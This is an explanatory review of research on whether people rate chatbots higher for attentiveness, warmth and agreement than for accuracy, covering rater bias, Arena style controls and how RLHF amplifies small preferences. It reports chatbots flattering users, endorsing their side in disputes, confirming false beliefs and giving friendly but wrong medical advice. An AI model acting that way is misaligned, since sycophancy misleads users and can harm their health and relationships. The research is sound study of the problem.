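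The results don't show how much of the appeal came from attention to the user. The relationship-seeking versions also joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, so users may have found them engaging for other reasons, such as their humor.

Appeal peaked at about λ = 0.5 and was lower for the most relationship-seeking version. The researchers also had an AI model score 100 chatbots on relationship-seeking and estimated that the median chatbot released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, somewhat less relationship-seeking than the version people liked best.

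The relationship-seeking versions' lead on engagingness also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to about 4 by the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. Preference labels usually record first impressions, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such labels overestimate how much people will appreciate relationship-seeking in the long run.

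They also randomly gave some participants a model that could see their earlier chats. These participants noticed, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among participants whose model had no memory. But they did not find their model more engaging, likeable or helpful than the others found theirs. This agrees with Akbulut and colleagues' result and comes from a larger sample and a longer period.

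Memory did make the model seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, and it raised people's impression that AI systems are conscious by 4.5 points. Relationship-seeking raised that impression by 11 points and engagingness by 7.4. People may reward signs of attention because they suggest a mind. If that explained the higher engagingness ratings, memory should have raised them by roughly 3 points, and a trial of this size would probably have detected the increase. The comparison is rough because the question about consciousness concerned AI in general, not the model people were rating, but it suggests that a stronger impression of a mind doesn't necessarily lead to a better rating.

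Users could even mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose model had no access to earlier chats, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised. Users are evidently poor judges of how much a chatbot draws on what they have told it. A warm tone may already produce some of the improvement in ratings that a developer expects from memory, so adding memory would improve them less.

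### Replies that take longer

Timing can serve as a cue without changing a reply's text. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 Americans an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some used it for creative work, such as inventing a slogan, and others for advice, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. The researchers randomly set the wait before each reply began at 2, 9 or 20 seconds. After three tasks, participants rated the replies from 1 to 7.

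Participants who waited 2 seconds rated thoughtfulness 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness averaged 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9. In their summary, the researchers say usefulness ratings were also higher after 20 seconds, but their tests support an increase only at 9 seconds. Ratings of clarity, trustworthiness and understanding of the task did not differ reliably with the wait.

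These effects are modest. Under the bell-curve assumption, a rating from the 9-second group would be higher than one from the 2-second group about 59% of the time for thoughtfulness and 58% for usefulness. In the Bradley–Terry model, the extra seven seconds would correspond to a γ between 0.3 and 0.4. This conversion is approximate because most ratings were close to the top of the scale. Participants also did not compare a fast reply with a slow one, so the figures can't predict how they would vote.

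Still, this is the clearest evidence in these trials that a cue can raise ratings without any change in answer quality. The same model wrote all the replies, and participants sent about as many prompts however long they waited. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others found it unimportant, and a few became frustrated or suspected a fault, especially after long waits. The belief that slower replies are more careful misled people here, because the software had held the replies back. That belief is often sensible, since reasoning models do take longer over hard problems.

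A delay suggests effort more than affection, but perceived effort was also associated with feeling heard among Wenger's participants. Tan and colleagues did not ask whether people felt heard, so their experiment can't show whether the slow replies seemed more attentive to the user or only more intelligent.

### When memory changes the answer

Unlike a delay, which can leave the answer unchanged, memory often changes what the chatbot says. Sometimes it improves the answer, as in the painkiller example, but it can also make the chatbot more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models responded with and without those conversations as context. Models tended to agree with users more when they had the context. The largest increases came from memory profiles, which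 summarize what a model has learned about a user. With such a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's measure of excessive agreement rose by 45%.

Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when the researchers gave it invented conversations, so some of the increase did not depend on knowing the user. The models reflected a person's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations.

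This complicates any comparison between a chatbot with memory and one without. If users preferred the first, they might be rewarding the attention, the better-fitted advice or the extra agreement. If they showed no preference, the benefit of one could be offsetting the drawback of another. A user might enjoy being remembered but be annoyed by advice that relies too heavily on something she said a month ago. Experiments with chatbots that validate the user can test agreement more directly. To isolate the effect of showing memory, researchers would have to give both chatbots the same remembered facts, keep their advice identical, and let only one mention those facts.

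## Whether people choose attentiveness over accuracy or honesty

A frightened daughter who prefers the version of Reply C with an added kind sentence loses nothing, because both versions give the same advice. She has more to lose when she prefers the worse reply. Researchers have mostly studied that conflict with chatbots that take the user's side, so the evidence is more about agreement than attentiveness.

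### How often chatbots take the user's side

Myra Cheng, who also led the HumT study, and her colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Nearly all the human answers were top-rated Reddit replies, and a few came from professional columnists. GPT-4o then classified every answer as explicitly approving of what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly disapproving, or neither.

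According to the paper's summary, the models approved "49% more often" than humans did, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated the figure as a ratio, reporting that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm readers' views. The Decoder reported the figure as percentage points.

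The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points. Among answers that took a side, humans approved 39% of the time. If the models had approved 49% more often in relative terms, their rate would have been about 58%. But the counts for each model in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint (2025), which has the same title as the *Science* article, give rates from 77% for a small Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek. The average is 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate, or 2.2 times that rate. (The *Science* article has 48 in its main text and 49 in its summary.)

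The size of the gap depends on which answers are counted. The models took no explicit side in 57% to 86% of their answers, depending on the model, and Cheng and colleagues excluded these because human checkers could not reliably tell tacit approval from neutrality. If these answers are included, the models still explicitly approved about twice as often as the humans (25% of answers on average, compared with 12%), but the gap is 13 points. Reddit may also be a harsh standard, since its voters might reward bluntness that few people would use with a friend.

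The models were also lenient when other people thought the user had clearly behaved badly. On 2,000 forum posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community answered yes, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models were tested in 2025, and newer ones may do better. Only an experiment can show whether people like this behavior.

### How people rate a chatbot that agrees

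Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the poster. In one, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read one reply, which either approved of their conduct or blamed them for it.

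In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. They told both to stay polite and empathic, to try to hold warmth constant while varying agreement.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the agreeing version. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The first two columns compare plainly worded replies that participants believed an AI had written.

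| Rating | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

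People gave better ratings to the agreeing chatbot, which left them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received the agreeing version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received the disagreeing one.

People moderately prefer replies that agree with them. If quality ratings in the live chats follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeing version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the disagreeing version about 59% of the time. The more agreeable reply also won 59% of the decided pairs in HH-RLHF and among Arena votes, although the exact match is partly luck because the measures are so different.

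It is harder to say whether these people chose agreement over accuracy, because nobody knows the accurate answer to most of their disputes. The only standard for the imagined disputes is Reddit's verdict. For the live chats, the researchers picked conflicts in which a reasonable person could side with either party, so some participants who were told they were in the right probably were. Both versions failed more clearly on honesty, since their verdicts were set before the participants told their stories.

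The participants don't seem to have noticed the bias. In their written comments, 7% of those who talked to the agreeing version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disagreeing version. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who mistake flattery for a fair assessment think they are getting both comfort and honesty, so their ratings reflect that mistake more than a preference for comfort over honesty.

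Making people more suspicious of the source would probably not help much. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower and its morals 1.09 points lower, but the agreeing reply swayed their view of the dispute just as much.

### Separating warmth from agreement

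The first experiment is the closest of the three to a test of responsiveness cues because it varied tone as well as agreement. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", without changing the verdict. The following differences from the plain reply that blamed the user are sums of the effects that Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint.

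| Reply | Quality | Would use it again | Trust in its morals | I was in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagrees, warm | +0.26 | +0.23 | +0.41 | +0.15 |
| Agrees, plain | +0.64 | +0.83 | +0.61 | +2.07 |
| Agrees, warm | +0.48 | +0.49 | +0.39 | +2.15 |

Agreement raised a reply's rated quality much more than warmth did. Warmth raised the quality rating of the disagreeing reply by 0.26 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.59, and lowered that of the agreeing reply by 0.16. On average across the two replies, it added only 0.05. The same pattern appears in the next two columns, but after a correction for the number of tests, it held only for moral trust.

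If the pattern is real, people value a friendly tone mainly when the news is bad. That would encourage a developer who wants an honest chatbot. Warmth restored about 40% of the disagreeing reply's loss in quality ratings and two-thirds of its loss in moral trust, and it hardly changed whether people thought they were in the right.

However, people may prefer the agreeing replies partly because the disagreeing ones are ruder. The plain disagreeing reply to the Christmas story tells the man that his insensitivity probably explains why his sister-in-law isn't close to his family. Many people would rate that reply lower even if they agreed with its verdict.

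The experiment also tested friendliness more than attention. All four replies discussed the particulars of the dispute, so they responded to what the user had written about equally. The result puts an upper limit on how much a friendly tone can matter in this setting, but it is not evidence about whether people reward a chatbot for remembering them or for responding to what they wrote.

In the live chats, the version that agreed with users may also have paid them more attention. It brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disagreeing version did, and kept the conversation on the user. Some of the users' apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for being the centre of attention, and identical instructions about tone would not have removed that effect.

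### Liking agreement or disliking opposition

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with blaming ones. They did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often read neutral replies as tacit approval. Their results would look much the same if people disliked being blamed but were indifferent to approval.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare with a chatbot before discussing a social issue online with another person. The chatbot supported the participant's view, opposed it, or, as a middle option, gave arguments on both sides. The study varied whether the chatbot agreed with participants, but not how attentive it was to them.

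| Chatbot | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 |
| Agreeing | 5.17 |
| Opposing | 4.56 |

People trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the one that took their side. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the 0.32-point difference between those two could easily be chance, but there is no sign that people trusted the agreeing chatbot more. They trusted the opposing chatbot least, but it did the most to make people open-minded, and those who had talked to it changed their opinions more in the discussion that followed. The agreeing chatbot had a different benefit, as people who had talked to it used more agreeable language with the other person.

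News chatbots that offer balanced viewpoints can also earn trust from people with different ideologies, according to *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026).

The social issues in Song's experiment were open questions, so it was natural to answer them with arguments on both sides. Somebody who asks whether she wronged her sister wants a verdict, and may be less content with a balanced reply. Still, Cheng's and Song's results are consistent if people will accept most replies that don't tell them they are wrong. Similarly, in the Meta study of preference data, replies that strongly challenged a valid claim lost far more often than they won.

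The wording of the painkiller prompt therefore matters. If the daughter only asks what her father can take, Reply A doesn't contradict anything she has said. If she writes that she is about to give him ibuprofen, the same advice conflicts with her plan, and she may approve of it less, however kindly the chatbot words it.

### Approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines what users approve of in conversations they choose themselves, rather than in material chosen by experimenters. It focuses on what it calls disempowerment, in which a chat leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers used an AI classifier to find conversations that could have this effect. In some, Claude had confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting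 them, called a partner "toxic", or written messages to a lover that the user seemed to send word for word.

Such conversations are uncommon. Among 1.5 million chats, the most frequent severe kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms than to the average conversation.

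When the transcript suggested that harm had followed, users who had adopted a false belief still approved more than average, but those who had adopted the chatbot's moral judgments or acted on its words against their own values approved much less.

People may withdraw their approval once they discover the damage, but the finding is partly circular. The evidence of a changed belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people are bound to write when they are pleased with the conversation, and the evidence of a regretted action included "it wasn't me", which signals displeasure. This problem has less effect on the result for conversations with only the potential for damage, because the classifier could flag them without an expression of pleasure or regret.

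The study didn't assign users to different kinds of reply, so it varied neither attention nor agreement. The flagged conversations contain plenty of both, along with a lot of help that users had asked for. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down also covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a more restrained reply. The data do show that users generally don't find these conversations off-putting while they are having them.

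Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering replies, as users' thumbs ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer that the reward model scored highest. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the rest, so the reward model neither favoured nor discouraged such replies. It may not have favoured them as users did because it was trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones.

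### Friendly answers that are wrong

Misinformation can be checked against the facts, unlike most answers about disputes or life advice. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a chatbot's conversational manner makes people believe it. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, people trusted the chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the answer made them more sceptical.

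This experiment varies something close to attention, but not agreement. Liao and Sundar attribute the result to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that a machine lacks human intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question. Both explanations support the view that signs of attention make a reply more convincing by making its source seem less like a machine.

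Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking manner did not raise ratings of helpfulness, which seems to be evidence against a bias toward responsiveness. But they asked people how helpful the model was, not whether they believed it, and even the most distant version held a conversation. A user can find two chatbots equally helpful and still check the friendlier one's answers less often.

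Another experiment, a laboratory study by Minjin Rheu and colleagues summarised by City University of Hong Kong, varied only how attentive a support chatbot was. One version gave feedback that depended on what the participant had said, and the other gave generic feedback. People rated the first more highly and felt more validated by it. Generic feedback had the most negative effect when the chatbot was labelled an expert, presumably because people expected more from it. So attention can raise ratings independently of agreement. But in emotional support, a reply that fits what the person said is a better reply, and neither chatbot had to get facts right.

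People who trust a wrong answer more because it is friendly might still choose a correct one over it. To find out, researchers would have to offer them both.

### The missing comparison

Medicine would suit such a test because doctors can determine which answer is correct. Researchers could write four replies to the daughter's question, all in an equally confident tone, with two recommending paracetamol and two recommending ibuprofen. In each pair, one reply would open with an attentive sentence and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length. The daughter has expressed no opinion about ibuprofen, so none of the replies could appeal to her by agreeing with her.

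Let d be the advantage in score that raters give the correct reply when both replies are plain, and let γ be what the attentive sentence adds when both are correct. If the two simply add up, then

P(attentive wrong reply beats plain correct reply) = σ(γ − d)

With the invented figures used earlier, d = 1 and γ = 0.4, adding the attentive sentence raises the wrong reply's vote share from 27% to 35%. About 460 judgments of each pair would usually be enough to detect that rise. A share well above 35% would mean that kindness also makes the error harder to notice, and a share well below 35% would mean that raters stop giving credit for kindness once they see that the advice is bad.

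Most people choose attentiveness over accuracy only if γ is larger than d, which depends as much on their knowledge as on their preferences. A nurse would give the safe answer a large advantage, so d would be large. For a rater who knows nothing about kidneys, d might be 0.1, and the same attentive sentence would then give the dangerous reply 57% of the votes. Values that low are plausible, since having fewer moderate errors gave a reply an advantage of only about 0.1 in the Arena votes that Li and colleagues analysed. A weak preference for attentiveness could therefore decide the vote on the questions where people most need a correct answer.

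A second round could reintroduce agreement by having the daughter say she plans to give her father ibuprofen. The wrong replies would then endorse her plan, and the correct ones would oppose it. A correct reply could still validate her feelings by telling her that her worry makes sense but her plan is unsafe. *Managing Anger* (2026) similarly separated validation from agreement. In that study, 1,208 people recalled an event at work that had made them angry, and a chat partner helped them see it differently, either with or without validating their feelings. Raters would be rewarding agreement if the attentive sentence won votes for wrong replies only when those replies also endorsed the daughter's plan. They would be rewarding attention itself if the sentence won about as many votes for wrong replies in the first round, when there was nothing to agree with.

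## Whether it matters who gives the rating and how it is asked

The rater in the painkiller experiment could be the daughter or a stranger who reads the transcript. A sentence about how worried she must be is addressed to her, and a paid labeller with no sick father may skim past it. Infants seem to need fewer social cues when they take part in an exchange than when they watch one. If adults are similar, the same cue could win votes from users but none from outsiders.

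### When the rater wrote the prompt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies (author-coupled labelling) than when independent raters do. They consider two reasons a rater might prefer a reply that endorses a user's mistake. The reply may feel more supportive, which could sway even a rater who knows it is wrong. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and pick the reply that seems true, which they call self-agreement. If self-agreement matters much, independent raters should favour these replies less often, because they are less likely to hold the belief than the person who stated it.

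Having strangers rate the replies, rather than the people who wrote the prompts, helps less when the misconception in a prompt is common. Suppose people who hold the misconception choose the reply that agrees with it 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time (both figures are invented). If the prompt writers rate, the agreeing reply wins 70% of the votes. If strangers rate, it wins 38% when one in five shares the misconception and 62% when four in five do, so separating the roles achieves little in the second case.

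Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture. Their experiments measured how existing reward models score replies that agree with or correct the user, and did not vary who supplied the labels. Self-agreement also can't explain a preference for attentive replies, since people can enjoy a kind sentence without holding a false belief. If author-coupling strengthens that preference, it must be because the author is the person addressed.

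In several of the best-known public collections, including Arena and PRISM, people rate responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF also chatted with the model they were judging, but for pay, in what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a simulated user role. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the 3,603 annotators for Community Alignment began some conversations with a prompt from the researchers and others with their own, and wrote every later prompt themselves. Conversations lasted two to four turns, so annotators wrote at least half of the prompts.

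Annotators in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement, so writing the prompt is evidently not enough to create one. Having something at stake may matter more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this preference as the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more minus the share in which it agreed less. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people with real problems want agreement most when the matter is serious, while crowdworkers playing a user find it easier to be strict. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so a cleaner test would compare the same Community Alignment annotators on their own prompts and on supplied ones.

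### Users, outsiders and experts

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or a Llama model, half about an emotional experience and half about a factual topic. The crowdworkers rated each of their conversations from 1 to 5. For 96 of the conversations, three third parties also read the transcript and rated it as if they were the user.

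The outsiders' ratings were a poor substitute for the users' own. Their average preference rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the user's for factual topics and 0.14 for emotional conversations, and the second figure could be due to chance. One user who was excited about moving out west scored the conversation 4 for empathy but only 1 for preference. The outsiders averaged 4.00 for empathy and 3.67 for preference, so they agreed with the user about the empathy but missed that the user hadn't liked the conversation.

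Some of this mismatch is noise, because the outsiders also agreed little with one another. Their agreement was below 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If it were 0.25, correcting for this noise would raise the correlation from 0.14 to only about 0.20.

But outsiders gave the emotional conversations slightly higher empathy scores than users did (4.10 against 3.87) and almost the same preference scores, although they read only about a third of those conversations. So disagreement between the two groups doesn't show that attention has a stronger effect on the person who receives it. Outsiders can evidently notice empathy in a transcript, but they seem not to know what the user wanted.

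A small pilot by Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, gives similar evidence. Participants compared three versions of each reply in their own conversations: the model's original, a second attempt that took their wishes into account, and one they had written themselves. Three outsiders then read seven of the conversations and guessed which versions the participants had preferred. They were right 50%, 72% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did badly at naming what participants had wanted from a conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Outsiders can also misidentify emotions. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which compared customers' reports of their feelings with outsiders' labels, outsiders labelled some of what customers called relief as gratitude.

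Experts are better placed to judge accuracy, but they don't necessarily agree about how a reply should sound. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts reviewed 50 samples of AI-written health advice. They broadly agreed on which advice was correct but disagreed about tone. Five of them praised the advice for drawing explicitly on the user's diary, so experts too can like replies that use what someone has said.

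Which chatbot laypeople prefer can depend on their education. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes people in urban India comparing transcripts from two chatbots, Verity and Max. Verity declined to prescribe medication, and participants found Max's replies more credible and easier to act on. Overall, only 54% chose Max on at least two of three occasions, but participants with less education tended to prefer Max and those with more tended to prefer Verity, a large difference (d = 0.78). Several participants said that a consultation without a prescription had little value. Participants seem to have wanted treatment more than warmth, so the study is stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters than that raters are swayed by attention.

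### Raters under strain

Hiring independent labellers would reduce self-agreement, but the labellers may be biased too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that paid raters under lasting strain come to prefer replies that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally, and that delay turning to anything else. The strain could come from prompts that describe abuse or self-harm, or from moderating violent content for the same employer, which some raters may also do.

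If raters' moods varied at random, their effects would largely cancel out over many labels. A shift in one direction does not cancel. Suppose strained raters supply a fraction f of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ. If p is the chance without strain, the chance across all labels is

p + fδ

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. With these values, a reply that would otherwise win half its comparisons wins 53%, which adds about 0.12 to its Bradley–Terry score. Collecting more labels would make the 53% estimate more precise but would not bring it back to 50%.

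Shared working conditions would also make raters less informative as a group. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and judgments within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This clustering makes the shift harder to measure without changing its size.

This is a proposal whose predictions have not been confirmed by data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim direct evidence that strain has altered anyone's preference labels. Strain could also have the opposite effect, by making raters impatient with sympathy.

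They make five predictions. Raters' preference for validation should grow as they see more disturbing material. In models trained on the labels, immediate validation should be strongest when users are distressed or lonely and weakest on neutral questions. Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should validate more and redirect less, and should lean toward support when a prompt is on the border between support and refusal. The first prediction is the most direct, but testing it requires companies' private records. The others concern finished models, which a developer could have made warm on purpose.

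### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings may not reflect any settled preference. They found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had rated nearly the same prompt and reply twice. In 20% of these cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times.

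Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a collection in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. To measure each rater's consistency, they compared the spread of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

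The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when only consistent raters voted, and 11 flipped when only inconsistent raters did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine the two counts. Filtering out inconsistent raters alone would then flip about 11% of verdicts. The consistency measure may also penalise good judgment, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices this will give more varied scores.

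PluriHarms raters judged prompts, not replies, so the result is not evidence that inconsistent raters favour warmth. It does show that inconsistent raters can lean in one direction, here toward leniency, so their ratings don't cancel out. The greeting in PRISM is more relevant to warmth. If people have no settled view of small courtesies, γ, the amount a cue adds to a reply's score, may depend on the setting in which they rate.

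### Ways to separate attention from accuracy

The most direct design uses matched pairs of replies that differ in one cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it and found that people chose the flattering version about half the time, but those people were reading replies to somebody else's prompt. Researchers could show the same pairs to people who had just written the prompt and to strangers. If an attentive sentence added 0.4 to a reply's score for the prompt's writers and nothing for strangers, the writers would choose the attentive version 60% of the time and the strangers 50%. About 400 judgments from each group would usually be enough to detect this difference.

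Developers could also ask for separate scores for correctness and manner, but raters find these hard to keep apart. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), outsiders rated 200 conversations on 18 qualities. In each conversation, one person recommended films to another. Many of the ratings merged into a single overall impression (a halo effect). Rapport stayed more distinct, but raters agreed less about it. With about five raters per conversation, average scores had a reliability of 0.69 for accuracy and 0.47 for rapport, where 1 is perfect. It would take about 13 raters per conversation to score rapport as reliably as accuracy. Attentiveness reached 0.63, so outsiders seem to agree more on whether someone is paying attention than on whether two people get on.

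A pharmacist could score the drug's safety while the daughter scores whether she felt understood. This would avoid some of the halo effect, but the developer would still have to decide how much each score counts.

Fact-checking before rating should increase d, the advantage that raters give the correct reply, without changing γ. Raters would then be less likely to choose bad advice, but they would still be biased toward replies that seem attentive. Liao and Sundar's experiment gives this design some support, since tools for checking a chatty chatbot's answers made people more sceptical. However, the experiment measured trust, not choices between replies.

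Delayed ratings could test whether a cue's appeal lasts. In Kirk's trial, much of the relationship-seeking models' advantage in engagingness faded over four weeks. But delay also adds noise. In Lubrano and colleagues' pilot, one of the outsiders had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later he made the same choices only 60% of the time. Forgetting moves every preference toward an even split, so researchers would need to check whether the preference for attentive replies fades faster than the preference for correct ones.

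Public rankings can adjust for style after the votes are in. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method that LMSYS used. For length alone, it amounts to

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γz)

where β is a model's strength after the adjustment and z is the difference in length divided by the combined length. A reply of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 500 gives a z of only 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. With length and formatting controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also includes a style control for a rival ranking.

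Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's controls to tone and emojis. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, so voters were not simply rewarding cheerfulness. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A harsh reply to such a request is a good answer, but the control counts its harshness as style.

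The tone control also can't account for whether a reply responds to what the user said, because the AI model that classified the replies had instructions to ignore the user's messages. Arena could add a measure of uptake, but uptake often goes with better-fitted advice, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect of answer quality along with any bias. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge a similar problem with length and propose randomised trials to address it.

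## How feedback training enlarges a small preference

A style control can correct a ranking after the votes are collected, but it doesn't undo the change in how a chatbot already trained on those votes writes. That change can be much larger than the preference that caused it. Shapira and colleagues, who conjecture that author-coupled labelling makes models more sycophantic, also worked out when training amplifies a behaviour and by how much.

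### How training reweights replies

Training usually gives a chatbot two competing goals: to write replies that score highly, and to stay close to the model it started as. Without the second goal, it could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to like. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes moving away cheap. The best solution is

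new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the reply's reward and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's replies, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

Suppose the starting model writes two replies equally often, and raters choose the first 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the first reply's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. At a pressure of 1, the trained model writes the first reply in 55% of the cases where it writes either, which matches the raters' split. At a pressure of 10, it writes the first reply in 88% of those cases, although raters only slightly preferred it.

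The same formula shows what happens to a behaviour that many replies share. Let g be any bounded measure of the behaviour, such as 1 for replies that have it and 0 for the rest. Then

new average of g − old average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's replies, is positive when replies with the behaviour tend to get larger weights. For a yes-or-no behaviour with a starting share of p, this becomes

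change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average weight of replies with the behaviour and m₀ the average weight of the others. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly divided. If it almost never recommends ibuprofen to people with kidney disease, training has little to amplify.

### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's replies to the daughter are attentive but wrong, like Reply B, that the rest are correct and plain, and that all replies within each group have the same reward. Raters choose an attentive wrong reply over a correct one 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.20. At a pressure of 1, the wrong replies have a weight of e^0.20 = 1.22 and the correct ones a weight of 1, so Z is 0.3 × 1.22 + 0.7 = 1.07. The share of wrong replies grows by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.22 / 1.07, or about 4 percentage points.

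The table also shows what happens if only 1% of the replies are attentive and wrong to begin with.

| How the reward is used | Share if it starts at 30% | Share if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Training, pressure 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| Training, pressure 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| Training, pressure 10 | 76% | 7.0% |
| Best of eight | 94% | 7.7% |

The last row describes a different way to use a reward model, in which the chatbot writes several replies and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. With eight replies, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) that at least one is attentive and wrong, and in this example any such reply scores higher than all the correct ones.

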